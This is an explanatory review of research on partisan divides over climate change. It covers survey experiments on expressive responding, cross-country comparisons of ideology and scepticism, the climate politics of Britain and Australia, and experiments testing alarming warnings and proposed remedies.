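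Even a reduction of a third may overstate how many people were hiding their beliefs, because respondents earn the money by giving the answer they expect researchers to mark as correct, whether or not they believe it. A Republican who sincerely rejects human-caused warming can easily guess what a university researcher thinks and may give that answer for a dollar. But a dollar may also be too little to make a determined partisan concede a point, so payment could miss some insincere answers.

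In 44 American studies, researchers used payments and other methods to reduce expressive responding, in which people answer to show party loyalty rather than to report what they believe. These methods cut the average difference between the parties from about 19 percent of the answer scale to 14 percent. Payments alone cut it by about a third. Matthew Graham argues in a 2026 review of this research, summarised by PoliSciData, that the field now needs experiments designed to show why people give partisan answers.

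### Photographs and lists

The clearest evidence that some people knowingly give false answers comes from a survey using photographs of two presidential inaugurations. In January 2017, Donald Trump's press secretary claimed that Trump had drawn the largest inauguration crowd ever. Within days, Schaffner and Luks (2017) reported in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration* that they had shown people a photograph of Trump's crowd and one of Barack Obama's much larger crowd from 2009, labelled only A and B, and asked which showed more people.

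Fifteen percent of Trump voters chose the picture with fewer people, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters and 3 percent of nonvoters. A few people in any survey misread a question or click carelessly, so perhaps 12 or 13 percent of Trump voters gave an answer they could see was false. Those more interested in politics did so more often. A 2023 replication found the same pattern with a smaller effect, according to FORRT's *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, a record of attempts to repeat the study.

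Nobody can run quite the same test on climate change, because no photograph shows what is warming the planet. The share of people who answer insincerely about the climate might be higher than 13 percent, since denying a scientific finding feels less absurd than denying what is on the screen. Many people also know which answer about the climate suits their party, whereas only those who recognised the photographs from the news could tell which answer favoured Trump. But the share might also be lower, because the dispute over the crowd was recent and about Trump himself.

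A list experiment tries to get honest answers by letting people keep their individual opinions hidden. Researchers randomly give half of the participants a list of perhaps four statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same list plus the statement of interest, such as "Human activity is warming the planet." If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 40 percent of people accept the extra statement. Researchers can then compare this figure with the share who agree when asked directly.

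List experiments in research on party bias have found no clear sign of expressive responding. In *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, Berinsky (2017) tried several ways of encouraging honesty about two political rumours: that Obama is a Muslim, which was popular among some Republicans, and that the federal government had a part in the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was popular among some Democrats. Hardly anyone stopped endorsing either rumour as a result.

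But list experiments are too imprecise to settle the matter. With 500 people in each group and a typical standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. An error the size of the one in the earlier example, in which polls miss a tenth of all Republicans, would therefore be hard to detect.

### What scientists believe and what respondents believe

In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan (2015) asked people what climate scientists think. He argues that a question about a person's own belief in global warming shows which side the person is on but almost nothing about what the person knows.

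He started from a similar problem with evolution. In a 2014 survey of 2,000 American adults, half the sample judged the statement that humans developed from earlier species of animals, and 55 percent called it true. The other half saw the same statement with "According to the theory of evolution" at the start, and 81 percent called it true. Without those words, a religious person with average science comprehension had about a 30 percent chance of giving the scientific answer, compared with 80 percent for a less religious person. That difference disappeared when the words were included.

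The same people took a nine-question climate test. Most of the questions began with "Climate scientists believe" or a similar phrase. The table summarises seven of them.

| What people had to judge | Correct answer | Percentage correct |
|---|---|---|
| Warming will flood many coastal regions | True | 81 |
| Which gas raises the temperature of the atmosphere | Carbon dioxide | 75 |
| Nuclear power contributes to warming | False | 52 |
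| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels will reduce photosynthesis | False | 32 |
| Warming will increase the risk of skin cancer | False | 31 |
| Warming has already made hurricanes more frequent and severe | False | 21 |
| Melting the North Pole's ice cap would raise sea levels | False | 14 |

The last answer surprises most people. Melting the ice at the North Pole adds almost nothing to the sea because that ice is already floating. The answer about hurricanes reflects the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which expressed low confidence that humans had affected hurricanes.

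Politics made almost no difference to people's scores on the climate test. In the same survey, 75 percent of people to the left of the political average said they themselves believed that human activity was the main cause of warming, compared with 22 percent of people to the right. Those who believed this scored no better than those who didn't, and the highest scorers were the most divided on the question. Kahan concluded that everyone knows what climate scientists believe.

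His own results show that this conclusion is too generous. People in both camps tended to agree with whatever sounded alarming. A liberal Democrat with an average score had an 80 percent chance of wrongly saying that scientists expect more skin cancer, and a conservative Republican with the same score had a 70 percent chance. Someone who thinks scientists blame warming for every misfortune will get the question about flooding right without knowing anything about flooding. Agreement between the parties on that question is therefore weak evidence that both understand the science.

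Kahan takes the wrong answers as a sign that climate change frightens people on the right as well as on the left. But people on the right rated the risk of global warming much lower in the same survey. A simpler explanation is that they consider climate scientists alarmists, and so expect them to predict skin cancer among other harms. A conservative could then report the scientists' opinion correctly on most points and sincerely disagree with it.

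Some questions about scientists still divide the parties. In Gallup's 2010 poll, the parties were 30 points apart on whether most scientists believed warming was occurring. Kahan suggests that people hear a question about scientific consensus as an accusation that they and their friends are idiots, and defend themselves. He may be right, but although he asked people the same evolution question with and without the opening words, he didn't do this for climate. The climate test and the belief question differ in subject as well as wording.

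None of this shows that people lie about their own beliefs. Kahan describes studies in which students who reject evolution learn how natural selection works as well as their classmates, yet still reject evolution afterwards. The same pattern appears in Pasek's finding that twice as many strong Republicans recognise the scientists' view as share it.

### What people do

People's actions can reveal beliefs that they conceal from pollsters. The best evidence would come from decisions in which a wrong belief costs money, such as buying a house near the sea. If a Republican denied warming in surveys but paid less for a house because it might flood, that would be some reason to doubt the survey answer. Researchers would need to compare similar houses and buyers, because Democrats and Republicans live in different places for many reasons unrelated to climate. The lower price might also reflect flooding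 that already happens, which buyers can worry about whatever they think causes it.

A 2013 survey of the four southeast Florida counties around Miami found residents as divided over global warming as the rest of the country, but Republicans and Democrats overwhelmingly agreed that local officials should work to reduce the risk from rising seas. The counties had adopted a joint plan with 110 measures, and Kahan reports that its approval caused no partisan division. Some measures protect hospitals and drinking water from the sea, while others promote public transport and energy efficiency to reduce emissions.

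Kahan, who was on a research team advising the counties, thinks people there used what they knew once nobody asked them to take sides. But a homeowner with salt water in the street can want a better drain and still blame natural cycles. The measures to cut emissions are harder to explain that way, though cheaper electricity and less traffic appeal to people of any politics. The example is better evidence that people who disagree about the cause can cooperate than that their disagreement is insincere.

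Evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that partisan beliefs can be sincere enough to change behaviour. In April 2020, Allcott and colleagues asked Americans to predict the number of confirmed cases that month. Democrats predicted more than Republicans, and paying participants for accuracy did not narrow the gap. Location data from millions of phones showed that people in Republican-voting counties practised less social distancing than people in Democratic-voting ones, even after the researchers accounted for other differences between the counties.

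That is a more demanding test than a survey, because people who privately feared the virus could have stayed at home without telling anyone. But the data describe counties rather than individuals, and some people may have gone out because they disliked restrictions, whatever they thought about the number of cases. People also have less reason to act on a private belief about climate change, since their own emissions don't noticeably affect their safety.

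### How much of the climate gap is real

Payment reduced the partisan gap by a third on average across Peterson and Iyengar's disputed questions. The same reduction would cut Gallup's 62-point gap over the cause of warming in 2026 to about 41 points. The gap on that question was 17 points in 2001, so even if every answer that year was sincere, the real gap would have more than doubled. Expressive responding could therefore account for part of the growth in the divide, but probably not most of it.

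This estimate applies only to questions of fact. Researchers can't pay respondents for a correct answer to "How much do you worry about global warming?" They can pay for a correct forecast about the next month, but not for one about a climate catastrophe at the end of the century. Malka and Adelman found no convincing evidence that people misreport their attitudes on prominent political issues, but researchers have tested for misreporting much less with attitudes than with factual beliefs.

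People's sincerity also seems to depend on the subject. Graham and Yair (2023) write that expressive responding is "not an all-or-nothing proposition". They found that belief in Trump's claim that he had won the 2020 election was unusually genuine compared with belief in other false claims. They also caution that ruling out expressive responding does not establish that people fully believe their answers. For example, a person can honestly report a hunch that they drop a week later.

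### Why an insincere answer can still guide a vote

Some researchers hoped expressive responding would be good for democracy, because people who knew the facts but denied them to pollsters could still use them when voting. Malka and Adelman think this is unlikely. The loyalty that makes someone give a partisan answer in a survey is still there on election day, and people find it easier to admit private doubts to a researcher who pays them a dollar than to their friends.

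Bullock and colleagues' own data support this. People's unpaid answers to factual questions were strongly related to how they voted, much more so than their paid answers. If the paid answers were closer to what people really believed, those beliefs had less to do with their votes than their party loyalty did.

Robbett and Matthews (2018) found that voting encourages partisan answers. They paid all participants for correct answers to political questions. Some earned the money if their own answer was right, while others voted in a group and earned it only if the majority was right. The gap between the parties was about 5 percentage points among people who answered alone and 13 among people who voted. One vote is unlikely to decide the group's answer, so a voter risks little money by choosing the party's answer. One vote is even less likely to decide a national election, so voters there have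 even less to lose by doing the same.

Changing someone's answer to one factual question may also fail to change their vote. In an experiment by Khanna and Sood (2018), some participants correctly read a table that contradicted their views and then dismissed the study behind it as not credible. Bisgaard (2019) found that partisans often accepted bad economic news about a president from their own party, but then held the president less responsible for the economy. A Republican who accepts that humans are warming the planet can likewise oppose a carbon tax because it would cost too much, or because China would go on polluting. The Global Climate Coalition was already making both arguments in 1990.

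## Comparisons between countries

In most countries, people with a hierarchical or individualistic outlook are only slightly more sceptical of climate science than other people. The larger division in the United States must therefore depend partly on American politics and not on outlook alone, although several other rich democracies have also been growing more divided.

### Ideology and scepticism in 25 countries

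In the spring of 2016, researchers surveyed 5,323 people online in 25 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from China. They asked about worldview and politics, and measured scepticism with a single question about the causes of climate change. After they excluded people who failed an attention check, about 160 remained per country. The table shows how scepticism correlated with three outlooks. A positive figure means people who were further right, more hierarchical or more individualistic were more sceptical.

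| | Right-wing position | Hierarchy | Individualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Australia | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| New Zealand | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Canada | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| United Kingdom | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Germany | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Average of the 24 countries other than the US | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Left-right position accounted for 19 percent of the variation in climate scepticism in the United States (the square of the correlation). The average correlation in the other countries would account for less than 1 percent. Even a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories, such as those about the death of Princess Diana, was correlated with climate scepticism in the United States (0.22) but not, on average, elsewhere (−0.02).

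The sample in each country was small, so each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.15. About three-quarters of the correlations were not statistically significant, but the survey would usually have missed a weak relationship.

*Truth over identity?* (2022) analysed a much larger survey, of 44,378 people in 21 European countries, Russia and Israel, and did find weak relationships. People on the left were slightly more concerned about climate change (correlations of 0.04 to 0.13), and so were egalitarians. Political and cultural outlook together explained about 4 percent of the variation in climate beliefs. In Kahan and colleagues' American survey, worldview, party and ideology explained 35 percent of the variation in concern. The 2022 paper had to use substitutes for Kahan's worldview questions, which probably explains some of the difference but seems unlikely to explain most of it.

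These results are compatible with Kahan's later view that worldviews divide people only after positions have become signs of group loyalty. But on this view, something other than worldview must explain why positions became signs of loyalty in the United States and not in most of Europe.

Tesler's international comparison suggests that party leaders partly explain the political divide over climate change. Only in the United States did greater interest in politics significantly predict both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. Zaller's model predicts this pattern if American leaders were sending opposite messages while leaders elsewhere mostly agreed. However, the result separates the United States from other countries less sharply than it seems to, because a country fails to show the pattern even if only one of the two relationships falls short of statistical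 significance.

### Education on the left and the right

Surveys in the United States had found that education was associated with greater concern about climate change mainly on the left. Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed (2020), in *Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs*, examined whether this was true in 64 countries, using three international surveys with more than 100,000 participants in total. They ranked countries by the UN's human development index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person.

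In countries at low and middle levels of development, more educated people held more pro-climate beliefs whatever their politics. In the most developed countries, the link was weaker on the right but still positive. Ellwood (2020), in *The link between education and support for climate change is weaker*, reports that education was associated with less concern on the right in only a few rich countries, including the United States.

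The next table shows how steeply support for climate policy rose with education in 22 European countries. Support rose twice as steeply in a country with a figure of 0.50 as in one with a figure of 0.25.

| | Less developed European countries | More developed European countries |
|---|---|---|
| People on the left on cultural issues | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| People on the right on cultural issues | 0.25 | 0.27 |
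| People on the left on economic issues | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| People on the right on economic issues | 0.23 | 0.32 |

Education made at least as much difference to people on the right in the richer countries as in the poorer ones. The gap between left and right widened because education made much more difference to people on the left, as in McCright and Dunlap's American figures.

Czarnek and colleagues sorted 44 countries by carbon emissions per person. In high-emission countries, education made people on the left see climate change as more serious (0.07) but had almost no effect on the right (0.01). In low-emission countries, education had a slightly larger effect on the right (0.11) than on the left (0.08).

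Comparisons like these can't show that education itself changes beliefs, because educated people differ from others in income, upbringing and much else. *Human Capital and Climate Change* (Angrist, Winseck and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using changes in compulsory schooling laws in 20 European countries. These changes kept some pupils in school longer than pupils born slightly earlier, for reasons unrelated to their opinions. An extra year of education substantially increased pro-climate beliefs and support for climate policy.

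Other countries show a hint of the American pattern. *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology*, a study of 10,641 people in 26 countries, found that people on the right trusted climate scientists less, and that this gap was larger among the more educated. But education's effect on the gap was small and uncertain, so it is weak evidence that educated people everywhere use their knowledge to defend their side.

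### Growing division in Western Europe

The United States has become less of an exception over time. In *Anomalous Anglophones?*, Smith and Mayer (2018) used a 2010 survey of 20 countries and found that party and free-market beliefs influenced climate attitudes most strongly in English-speaking countries, less in Western Europe, and only to a limited extent in formerly Communist countries.

Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan (2024), in *Long-run trends in partisan polarization of climate policy-relevant attitudes across countries*, followed 36 countries from 1993 to 2020 and measured how much of the variation in people's answers could be predicted from the party they supported. This share grew substantially in the United States, other English-speaking countries and much of Western Europe, but not elsewhere. Overall disagreement did not grow as much, so the change was mostly partisan sorting.

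The issues that divided party supporters also differed between countries. In English-speaking countries, supporters of the main parties came to disagree more about how dangerous climate change is. In Western Europe, the larger division was over whether to accept higher prices, higher taxes or a lower standard of living to protect the environment, and it mostly involved supporters of Green and radical-right parties.

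Such a division grew quickly in Germany. Coffé, Crawley and Givens (2026), in *Growing Polarisation*, used a panel survey from 2016 to 2022 and found that left and right had moved apart over climate change, mostly because of people with right-wing views on cultural issues. Victoria University of Wellington's *Widening political gap deepens cracks in NZ climate consensus* (2026) links the German trend to support for the radical-right party Alternative for Germany, and reports a widening gap in New Zealand. Ladini (2026), in *Populist Attitudes, Ideology, and Climate Change Beliefs*, compared six European countries and found that doubts about human-caused warming were more strongly related to right-wing and populist attitudes in Germany and Sweden than in the other four. Human psychology can't have changed much in Germany in six years, so the division must have grown because of changes in the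 country's politics or economy.

Radical-right parties may be part of the reason voters are more divided on climate in some countries than in others. According to Impakter's *Populist right voters back climate action but not at any cost*, these parties' voters differ most from other voters on climate where the parties are more hostile to environmental policy and where Green parties are stronger. But a party may also be hostile to environmental policy because its voters already were.

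A survey of 714 politicians and 18,281 citizens in eight countries, including Australia, Germany and Norway, found a wider gap between left and right on climate change among politicians than among citizens. AlphaGalileo's *Political representatives more polarized on climate change than their constituents* (2026) reports that right-wing representatives were more sceptical about human-caused warming than right-wing voters. One would expect this if leaders were polarizing their voters, but also if people with strong ideological views were more likely to go into politics.

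Oxford Sparks' *European public opinion on climate change has become politicised* describes a study of 21 European countries in which voters for mainstream left and mainstream right parties differed in their climate attitudes, even though those parties' leaders largely agreed. Elite cues may therefore widen a modest division that values or trust in scientists would produce anyway.

*Europeans’ climate consciousness* compares surveys from 2016–17 and 2020–22 and finds that concern about climate change rose overall, even as Europe became more divided over it. In Western Europe, concern rose more on the left than on the right, and it changed little among radical-right voters.

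### Britain's consensus and how it weakened

Margaret Thatcher, a trained chemist and the Conservative prime minister from 1979 to 1990, believed in free markets as firmly as any American Republican of the time. In September 1988, three months after Hansen's testimony to the Senate, she warned the Royal Society that humanity might have begun "a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". In a speech at the United Nations the next year, she called for an international climate agreement. She wrote much more sceptically about climate campaigners in a 2002 book, but her party had still not made opposition to climate science part of its identity.

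In 2008 the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3. It required Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 80 percent below 1990 levels by 2050. A Labour government introduced the bill, and the Conservatives under David Cameron, who were trying to win over environmentally minded voters, had called for such a law. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government strengthened the target to net zero, meaning that Britain would remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emitted.

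The consensus weakened first over cost. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government delayed some climate measures, saying it was still committed to tackling climate change but that the measures would cost people too much. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the party's new leader, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. Ward (2025) disputed her case in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*.

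Badenoch supported May's target when the Conservatives were in power. By July 2026 she was vetting 2,000 prospective candidates, including former members of Parliament, and said that anyone who still believed in net zero targets would not be allowed to stand. Barber (2026), in *Kemi Badenoch criticised for vowing to purge former Tory MPs*, also reports that the party accepted £50,000 in January 2025 from the chair of Net Zero Watch, which campaigns against the target. That is a small sum for a national party, and the candidate rule probably matters more because it excludes the Conservatives most likely to tell other Conservatives that the target is worth keeping.

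### Australia's fights over carbon pricing

Australia could have gone the same way as Britain. Both its main political groups, the Labor Party and a conservative coalition led by the Liberal Party, promised a system of tradable emission permits before the 2007 election. Labor won, and the Liberal leader Malcolm Turnbull agreed to support its scheme. In December 2009 Liberal members of Parliament voted 42 to 41 to replace him with Tony Abbott, who opposed the scheme. The Senate rejected it the next day.

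One changed vote would have kept Turnbull as leader, although the Liberals who disliked the scheme would presumably have continued to resist it. Labor's Julia Gillard promised before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax, then introduced a carbon price in 2012. Abbott made abolishing it a central promise of his successful 2013 campaign and repealed it in 2014.

The 2016 survey is consistent with the contrast with Britain, where being right-wing was only weakly related to scepticism. The difference between the two countries is not quite statistically significant for left-right position but is clearer for hierarchical views. In Australia, scepticism had a correlation of only 0.10 with position on a separate liberal-to-conservative scale, perhaps because the main conservative party is called Liberal.

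Australia's Labor Party put a net zero target into law in 2022. In September 2026 the coalition promised to repeal that law, along with vehicle efficiency standards and limits on emissions from large industrial sites (MacroBusiness, 2026, *Coalition sound and fury about energy nothing*). The coalition had itself introduced one of these policies (Hannam, 2026, *Dumb and desperate*). In December a new conservative state government removed climate change from its list of ministries (Hannam, 2026, *State LNP drops "climate change" from portfolio list*).

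### Fossil fuels, party systems and conservative media

Fossil fuels are the most obvious explanation for the contrast. Coal is one of Australia's largest exports, and the 2016 survey found that right-wing views were more closely related to scepticism in countries with higher carbon emissions per person. The researchers suggested that high emissions indicate a larger industry with more to lose, and more people whose way of life would have to change. The response to ozone depletion supports this idea. The United States banned chlorofluorocarbons in aerosols in 1978, when the evidence that they damaged ozone was still uncertain, and met little organised resistance because substitutes were fairly cheap.

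But across 22 European countries, Czarnek and colleagues found that emissions made no clear difference to how far left and right disagreed about whether climate change was happening or who was causing it. Left and right disagreed more about climate policy in countries with lower emissions. Emissions are also an imperfect measure of the fossil fuel industry's political influence. Britain had coal mines and North Sea oil, but Thatcher had fought a bitter strike by the coal miners' union in 1984 and 1985, so her party had little reason to protect coal.

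Party systems and newspaper ownership don't explain the contrast on their own either. Britain, Australia and the United States all elect their lower houses from single-member districts, which favours two large parties, yet Britain's large parties agreed on climate for most of two decades. Rupert Murdoch's company owned much of the Australian press, but it also owned *The Sun* and *The Times* in Britain. Conservative media may still have mattered, because newspapers with the same owner can take different positions and British broadcasters must follow impartiality rules.

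Comparing Britain and Australia cannot separate these explanations, because the two countries differ in too many ways at once. Even if a researcher scored each country only as high or low on fossil-fuel production, two-party competition and conservative media, there would be eight possible combinations, and a fair test would need several countries of each kind. Even a comparison of 25 countries may depend on a few, such as the United States, Australia and Canada, that are all rich, English-speaking and heavy users of fossil fuels. These countries also influence one another, since a shared language makes it easy for an Australian politician to borrow an argument from an American think tank.

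Changes within a country are more informative, because much about the country stays the same. Before the Conservatives turned against the Climate Change Act, Britain's voting system had not changed and its fossil-fuel production was falling. But GB News, a right-leaning television channel, had launched in 2021, and energy prices had risen sharply in 2022. Reform UK, a radical-right party opposed to net zero, had also taken many Conservative votes in the 2024 election. Competition for those voters gave Badenoch a reason to abandon a target she had supported, whether or not Conservative voters had changed their minds about the science.

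## Experiments with catastrophe warnings and the remedies attached to them

Britain's parties disagreed about the cost of climate policy before they disagreed much about the danger. Voters usually hear about the danger and the policy together, because people who warn of a catastrophe also say how to prevent it. In experiments, researchers can vary the warning and the remedy separately.

In the largest experiments, gloomy warnings changed few people's beliefs about climate change in either direction. They made people more willing to share climate information, but may have slightly reduced conservatives' support for climate policy. The remedy attached to a warning can also affect whether Republicans believe it, although fewer studies have tested this and their results are less certain.

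### Dire messages and belief in a just world

The idea that frightening messages backfire owes much to Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). They argued that news of terrible consequences threatens people who believe the world is just, orderly and stable. Such people may find it easier to doubt that the planet is warming than to accept that warming will ruin the lives of people who did nothing to cause it.

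In the first experiment, researchers measured 97 Berkeley undergraduates' political attitudes, scepticism about global warming and belief that the world is just. Some students then read a doomsday message, and others read a more positive one about technology that could reduce emissions. *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*, a press release reposted by Resilience, reports that the doomsday message made students more sceptical, particularly those who believed strongly in a just world. Students who read the positive message were more open to believing in global warming.

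In the second experiment, half of the 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the other half unscrambled ones such as "Often, justice will not prevail". They all then watched videos warning about global warming. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that people who had unscrambled the reassuring sentences were 29 percent more sceptical and 21 percent less willing to act.

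Neither experiment isolates the effect of a frightening message. In the first, the positive message was less frightening and also offered a solution, and either difference could have caused the result. In the second, everyone saw the same warnings, so the experiment tested the effect of thinking about justice.

The samples were also small. If half of the 97 students read each message and half of each group believed strongly in a just world, each combination had about 24 students. The margin of error on the difference between believers' and non-believers' reactions would be about 0.8 standard deviations, far more than the usual effect of a short climate message in larger studies. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), a team that again included Feinberg, judged the original studies too small to detect a plausible effect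 reliably and proposed repeating the research with 6,860 people.

### Whether warnings push Republicans away

In *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, Hart and Nisbet (2011) had 240 adults read simulated news stories about how climate change might harm the health of different groups of people. They reported that the stories widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans in support for climate policy and made Republicans less supportive. Matthew Nisbet, whose brother Erik was one of the two researchers, wrote in Big Think that stories about risks to people in the reader's own state or city were less likely to divide the parties.

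Even if half of the 240 participants were Republicans, the evidence for this boomerang effect came from about 120 people, split between different stories. The effect could easily have been due to chance, or real but much smaller than it looked.

A far larger American study, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), found little sign that messages affect the parties differently. The 25 researchers, who included Feinberg, Willer, Hart and Erik Nisbet, were testing the best-known findings in their own field. They first ran five replications of three highly cited strategies with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that any of the strategies was persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. The journal had accepted their plan in advance, so they had less reason to report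 only the successes.

Six of the ten messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. Their effects were similar across the parties, so they would hardly change the partisan gap. None of them increased donations to environmental causes.

These results make it unlikely that a single short message drives many Republicans away. They are weaker evidence about the effect of hearing hundreds of warnings over ten years, mostly from disliked politicians, which no survey experiment can reproduce. Merkley and Stecula think the backlash against Democrats developed through this kind of repeated exposure.

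### A gloomy message in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One message presented scientific facts about the effects of climate change in the "doom and gloom" style of news reports. A control group read a passage from a literary text instead.

The table compares the average effect of the gloomy message with that of the most successful message on each measure. Belief and policy support are on scales from 0 to 100.

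| Measure | Gloomy message | Most successful message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change and its dangers | No clear change | Making the danger feel close to home: +2.3 |
| Support for nine climate policies | No clear change | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future: +2.6 |
| Willingness to share climate information on social media | +12.1 percentage points | The gloomy message |
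| Number of trees planted by doing a tedious task | Fewer | None increased it |

Three of the four questions about belief concerned danger: whether climate change was a serious threat to humanity, whether it was a global emergency, and whether the world must act to avoid a catastrophe. People who had just read a series of alarming facts were no more likely to agree. Average belief was already about 86 out of 100, which left little room for an increase, but several other messages raised it slightly.

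The gloomy message made participants more likely to say they would post a fact about how much eating less meat and dairy could reduce emissions from food. The study doesn't show whether they would have shared the warning itself, so the large effect on sharing is less impressive than it looks.

To plant trees, participants searched pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for one tree, up to eight. The gloomy message may have reduced planting by making a single tree seem pointless. But the messages that reduced planting also took the longest to complete, and participants may have lost patience. When the researchers accounted for the time spent on the messages, some of the reductions remained and five other messages appeared to increase planting.

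The clearest sign of backfire was that the gloomy message reduced support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 out of 100. However, the researchers asked about belief only after the messages, so they had to estimate each person's initial belief.

Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, analysed 51,224 of the participants by political ideology. They split each country's sample in half and classed the more right-leaning half as "conservatives". The gloomy message reduced conservatives' support for climate policy, and its effect on them was 1.7 points worse than on liberals. It had no clear effect on either group's belief in climate change.

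A difference of 1.7 points on a 100-point scale is small and may be due to chance. The researchers made the same comparison for all eleven messages, and only this one showed a significant difference in policy support. If none of the messages affected the two groups differently, there would still be a roughly 30 percent chance of at least one result this strong or stronger among the eleven.

Conservatives' behaviour in the tree-planting task suggests that something besides gloom also put them off. In the control group they planted as many trees as liberals did, about five each, although they believed less in climate change. Eight of the eleven messages reduced their planting, including one about successful protests and other collective action. Some conservatives may be willing to plant trees unless the planting is presented as a way to fight climate change.

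### Crisis language and stated uncertainty

The gloomy message differed from the control text in dozens of ways. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports a narrower experiment, with 10,527 people, that tested the effect of adding a single alarming claim to a message. Some read that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis.

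The first message greatly improved people's estimates of how many scientists agree, and slightly increased their own belief and worry. The second message, which called climate change a crisis, worked equally well. Both messages had larger effects on people who were further to the right or trusted climate scientists less, probably because those people had underestimated the scientific agreement by more. Neither message directly increased support for public action.

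Scientists who warn about a tail risk also have to admit uncertainty. Earlier research reviewed in *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, the plan for an American experiment, found that scientists who state their uncertainty gain trust on average, though the results depend on the context and some studies found the opposite. People also tended to credit scientists with more expertise when the scientists presented both sides of an argument.

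Most of that research was not about climate scientists, whom people judge differently from other scientists. It also leaves out opponents such as oil companies and their allies, who stressed uncertainty and claimed that governments should therefore wait. When a scientist admits uncertainty in a survey experiment, nobody makes that argument to the audience.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

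Some people may doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy proposed for it. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) gave this tendency its name. On their account, a Republican who hears about climate change feels threatened by the regulations and taxes that would follow if the warming were real, and is not especially afraid of the warming or hostile to science.

In one experiment, participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then assessed a policy to address the warming. When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22 percent of Republicans believed temperatures would rise by at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, for example through innovative green technology, 55 percent did. Democrats' answers did not depend on the policy.

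The same thing can happen on the left. In another experiment, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often violent home break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. This makes it harder to argue that conservatives are simply more resistant to evidence.

But these experiments were small, with samples of 120 to 188 people, according to Duke University's press release *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014). Even if half of the largest sample were Republicans, the 33-point difference between the two policies would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so the true difference could be less than half of what the researchers found.

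Even people who don't dislike a proposed solution may doubt the warning attached to it, because they use the solution to infer who is behind the warning. Campbell argued that a proposed solution should logically have no influence on belief in the problem. That is true of the solution itself, but not necessarily of what people infer from it about its proposers. A Republican who sees a temperature forecast alongside a carbon tax may guess that the forecast comes from Democrats or environmentalists, and trust it less. Researchers could separate this explanation from aversion to the solution by telling participants that the forecasters had no part in proposing the policy and disagreed with it.

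Surveys can't easily show whether beliefs about climate change shape views of climate policy or the reverse. In the 2014 carbon-pricing experiment, belief in climate change accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in support for the plan among Republicans and 15 percent among Democrats. Van Boven and colleagues pointed out that opposition to the policies might be reducing belief in climate change, as solution aversion would predict, rather than disbelief causing the opposition.

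People who dislike a remedy do not always deny the problem. Rishi Sunak, for example, objected to the cost of climate measures without denying climate change. Solution aversion may depend on whether a party's leaders attack the science as well as the cost. A short experiment among Americans can't test that, because Republican leaders have attacked both for decades.

### The same alarming study with different remedies

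For *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015), Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues ran a larger experiment on the same theme, with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Geoengineering means altering the Earth's environment on a large scale to offset warming, for example by reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide from the air. The researchers expected it to appeal to hierarchical individualists because it presents climate change as solvable through technology and enterprise.

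Everyone read the same alarming scientific article, which the researchers had assembled from real ones. It warned that carbon dioxide would stay in the air longer than scientists had thought, and that even the limits then under discussion would not stop the sea from flooding coasts and islands, or prevent droughts like the 1930s Dust Bowl on several continents. It also said that some of the changes were already irreversible and that the risks would last over 1,000 years even if emissions stopped at once.

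Before reading the article, each participant read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions, and in another they called for investment in geoengineering. The third was about property developers paying for traffic lights. Unlike in Campbell and Kay's experiment, the scientists proposing the remedy had clearly not written the alarming article, so the remedy gave readers less reason to suspect the people who had.

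People with opposed worldviews disagreed less about whether the article was sound if they had first read about geoengineering rather than emission limits. In *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, an earlier version of the paper, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues report the results for each group. Hierarchical individualists, the more dismissive group, rated the article 0.17 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the one about emission limits, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower.

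The geoengineering story left people no less divided than the traffic-light story did, while the call for stricter limits made Americans more divided. The experiment therefore suggests that an unwelcome remedy can add to the division, but gives less reason to think that a welcome one removes it. The two groups' disagreement about the danger of climate change did not differ significantly between the three stories.

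Kahan and colleagues found that participants who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than those who read about traffic lights, by 0.13 standard deviations. Some critics had feared that people who heard about geoengineering would stop worrying about climate change.

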